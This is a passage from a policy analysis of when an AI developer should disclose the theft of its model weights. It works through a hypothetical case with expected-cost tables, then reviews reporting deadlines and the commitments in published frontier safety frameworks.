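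| Choice on day 4 | State keeps it (50%) | Criminals sell it (30%) | Leaker publishes it (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 30 | 80 | 130 | 65.0 |
| Confidential report with limited warnings | 22 | 40 | 58 | 34.6 |
| Early public disclosure | 30 | 45 | 60 | 40.5 |
| Public attribution | 38 | 70 | 85 | 57.0 |

For the confidential report, for example, the expected cost is 0.5 × 22 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 58 = 34.6. Silence has the highest expected cost, because nobody prepares for the misuse and the theft often becomes public anyway. Attribution does badly on day 4 because the government has an even chance of accusing the wrong party.

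### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Silence | Confidential report | Early publicity | Attribution | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 34.6 | 40.5 | 57.0 | Confidential report |
| The intruder has certainly gone | 65.0 | 34.6 | 30.5 | 47.0 | Early publicity |
| Private warnings alone prevent 20% of misuse, not 40% | 65.0 | 42.8 | 40.5 | 57.0 | Early publicity |
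| Misuse is three times as costly | 147.0 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 98.0 | Early publicity |
| Publicity prevents no more misuse than private warnings | 65.0 | 34.6 | 44.6 | 61.1 | Confidential report |
| A hidden theft never comes out | 41.0 | 34.6 | 40.5 | 57.0 | Confidential report |

The choice depends most on the assumed chance that the intruder is still inside. Early publicity prevents an extra 4.1 units of misuse on average, so it is worth the risk if that chance is below about 20% (4.1 divided by 20). Larkfield can lower the chance itself by finding and closing the remaining ways in.

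The choice also depends on whether the people Larkfield warns act on the warning. If private warnings prevent less than about a quarter of the misuse, early publicity does less harm, even while the intruder is still inside. Some British hospitals ignored alerts before WannaCry, so private warnings could go unheeded, although people may ignore a public announcement too.

Larkfield can make a sensible choice on day 4 without knowing who took the model, because a confidential report scores best whichever of the three possible thieves is responsible. Its advantage over early publicity ranges from 8 units if the thief is a state to 2 if the thief is a leaker.

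Silence is the best choice only if two assumptions both change, so that the thief is certainly a state and the chance of exposure is below 4%. The expected loss from silence is then below 20 + 0.04 × 50 = 22 units, the expected loss from a confidential report. If only twenty people know and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance of a staff leak would stay below 4% for about two years. But the thief's engineers could also reveal the theft, and Larkfield would be breaking the law the whole time.

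### Day 15: the intruder is out

The Attorney General has approved a delay until day 40, because the FBI is tracing the servers that received the model and an announcement would lead the thief to abandon them. On Saturday, day 13, Larkfield closed all three ways into its network at once. It has found no sign of the intruder since, but it still doesn't know who the thief is.

No new duty has begun. If the theft had injured someone, California's 15-day deadline would now be about to expire.

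Larkfield has sent other AI developers technical traces of the intruder and told the maker of the remote-access program about the flaw. It has also given several large software makers controlled access to the model so they can look for weaknesses in their own products. One rival has found the same intruder in its network and has asked for two weeks to remove it.

If Larkfield considered only its own network, it would announce the theft now. But the announcement could do the rival the same 20 units of damage that Larkfield feared for itself on day 4, so Larkfield waits. About 300 people now know about the theft. If each has the same 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance that any of them will do so in the next 45 days is only about 4%.

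Larkfield also prepares a short statement, which it will publish within hours if a reporter calls or the model appears for sale. If a leaker posts the model, Larkfield will confirm that it is real, since anyone can then test it and defenders need to know.

### Day 60: the announcement

The rival removed the intruder by day 30. On day 58, the software maker released a fix for the flaw. Investigators now think a state is the most likely thief, because nobody has offered the model for sale or published it.

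The Justice Department had extended the delay from day 40 to day 70 so that the FBI could keep watching the servers. The government still had a reason to wait, but after day 30 Larkfield had little to gain by waiting, and organisations it had not warned were missing a chance to prepare. The extension allowed Larkfield to stay silent but did not require it to. Larkfield waited anyway, partly because it did not want to anger officials who could restrict its exports, as the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's in June 2026.

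On Thursday, day 60, the FBI finishes its work and the department ends the delay. Larkfield has until the following Wednesday to file. It announces the theft on Friday morning, confirming that the copy is complete but not commenting on the suspect. It also urges everyone who uses the remote-access program to install the fix, so readers can act on the news even though it comes almost two months after the theft.

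### Month 6: whether to name the state

By late August, American intelligence agencies are 90% confident that a particular country's military holds the model. Their best evidence is intercepted messages that they can't publish. Larkfield has no new duty to report, but state reporting deadlines would begin if it learned that someone had used the copy to injure people. California takes these reports through a confidential portal that the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

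The government can protest privately, impose sanctions, publicly name the state or take no visible action. Under the earlier assumptions, naming the state has an expected loss of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 25 = 9.7 units, which is lower than the 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 25 = 16.5 units on day 4. To be worthwhile, naming it must still achieve something worth at least 9.7 units, such as persuading allies to join sanctions.

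Public accusations have a poor record of deterring hackers, so a general hope of deterrence would not be enough reason to name the state behind the theft. A private protest is a better first step, because the government can still go public if the protest fails. If the government does name the state, it should avoid making a specific threat that it may not want to carry out.

### Who pays for each choice

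The expected costs on day 4 fall on different people.

| Who pays | Silence | Confidential report | Early publicity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 24.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Everyone else, through misuse | 41.0 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

Larkfield does best with a confidential report, but the people at risk from the model do best with public disclosure. Both lose from silence on average, so a developer that doesn't know who the thief is has a selfish reason not to stay silent.

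That reason weakens once the developer is sure that a state took the model. Larkfield then expects to lose 0.2 × 50 = 10 units by staying silent, the same as by announcing the theft. If its executives think they can halve the chance of exposure, the expected loss from silence falls to 5 units. Silence is then 5 units better for the company than an announcement, but 8 units worse for other people, because misuse does 20 units of harm instead of 12. A company that considers only its shareholders would stay quiet even though the total loss would be greater.

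The developer may also want to name a state when the government does not. Investors and customers may forgive a company robbed by a foreign intelligence service more easily than one robbed by a dishonest contractor. Larkfield would get this benefit, while the government would face damaged relations with that state and questions about its response.

Adding up these costs overstates how much concealment harms society, because some of Larkfield's legal costs are payments to other investors. Without Larkfield's market and legal costs, the totals are 41 units for silence, 24.6 for a confidential report, 30.5 for early publicity and 47 for premature attribution. The confidential report still has the lowest total, but silence now ranks ahead of premature attribution.

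### The best case for each approach

The best reason to disclose a theft early is that outsiders can't check the developer's excuse for waiting. The choice depends heavily on how likely it is that an intruder is still in the developer's systems, and the developer both supplies that estimate and benefits from delay. It can nearly always say that its investigation is incomplete. A fixed announcement date would limit how long it could delay on those grounds.

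Publicity also brings in people whom neither the company nor the government would think to ask. Arnold and Llerena point out that most outside experts on the Hugging Face intrusion did not work for the government, and that employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and sceptics all asked useful questions. After a theft, such people could help judge how dangerous the stolen model is. But they would need more detail than a two-sentence announcement gives, and some of that detail would also help the thief.

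Confidential reporting is attractive because it keeps the other choices open. On day 1 Larkfield knew about only 80% of the copy and might have accused its own engineer if it had gone public then. This argument applies mainly to the first weeks, because after day 30 Larkfield learned little that would have changed its announcement.

Silence makes most sense if the thief took something worthless, such as fake model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to use decoys, including fake weights, to detect intruders and learn their tactics. A thief who copied a decoy might spend months trying to make it work, and an announcement would end the deception. Silence can also help if the thief took real weights and spies can watch the laboratory that holds the stolen copy.

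In both situations, the developer could still tell the FBI without alerting the thief, so these arguments for hiding a theft from the public give the developer almost no reason to hide it from the government.

### Who should decide when they disagree

A developer should not have the final say over whether the government learns of a theft, because it can sometimes gain by hiding a danger to others. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring a developer to notify an agency within 24 hours. The agency would then coordinate any effort to contain the damage. The developer and the agency would appoint contacts in advance, and emergency phone lines would stay open day and night, as they do for American nuclear incidents. Laboratories that report to the National Institutes of Health must already do so within 24 hours if an organism escapes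 containment.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a longer deadline. Governments would require large developers to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The report would be exempt from public-records laws, but the agency would share it with other federal agencies and national laboratories. Larkfield could have met this deadline even if it had reported only after removing the intruder, when it was too late for the FBI to watch the intruder at work. Requiring a phone call within 24 hours and a written report within 15 days would combine the advantages of both proposals.

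The government should decide whether to name a foreign state, since it has the intelligence and faces most of the consequences if the accusation is wrong.

Neither the developer nor the government should have sole control over whether the public learns of the theft. Securities law already offers a rough compromise for listed companies by setting a disclosure deadline that the Attorney General can postpone for a limited time. Larkfield would have had to announce the theft by day 130, unless the SEC made a special order. A private developer has no such deadline, although its stolen model could be just as dangerous. Lawmakers could give every frontier developer the same deadline and let the government seek the same limited delays.

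Sometimes the government will want to warn people while the developer wants to keep the theft quiet. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have the power to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. Developers might be less willing to report if officials could publish anything they were told. Officials could reduce this reluctance by first publishing only the flaw and its fix, without naming the developer.

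Officials can have selfish reasons for silence too: they might want to avoid embarrassment, or to keep using the same flaw for their own spying, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Someone outside the agency should therefore know about any long delay. Representative Moran's bill would provide this check through its notices to Congress.

### What developers have promised to do

Leading developers made their clearest promise by signing the EU code, which explicitly covers stolen weights. Their own published policies are much less specific.

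OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. After an incident, the company checks whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under its voluntary commitments. The framework doesn't specifically commit OpenAI to telling anyone about stolen weights.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model has reached a critical level of capability and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The section on disclosures doesn't mention theft, but the framework counts harm from exfiltrated models as a misuse risk, so a stolen copy of a very capable model could arguably qualify. Even then, "aim to" gives Google a lot of discretion.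 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) called nearly identical wording "fairly vague" and scored it 50%.

xAI has moved toward promising only what the law requires. In December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that after learning of an imminent threat, "we may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". The incident section of its June 2026 framework omits this sentence. xAI (2026) instead promises to give the authorities a copy of its incident report "when reportable under applicable laws and regulations". For a theft that has hurt nobody, American law would often require no report.

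Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic security standard, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That promise concerned a model's abilities, not its theft. The institute found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. A month later, Anthropic published a compliance framework which, it says, covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents.

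Vague promises would leave a developer to work out its response during the emergency. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and notes that model theft falls largely outside existing frameworks. It recommends standard response plans and exercises that simulate a theft. An exercise based on Larkfield's first four days would show whether a company knows whom to call at the FBI, who can order a trading ban, and which directors can meet at short notice to decide whether the theft is material.
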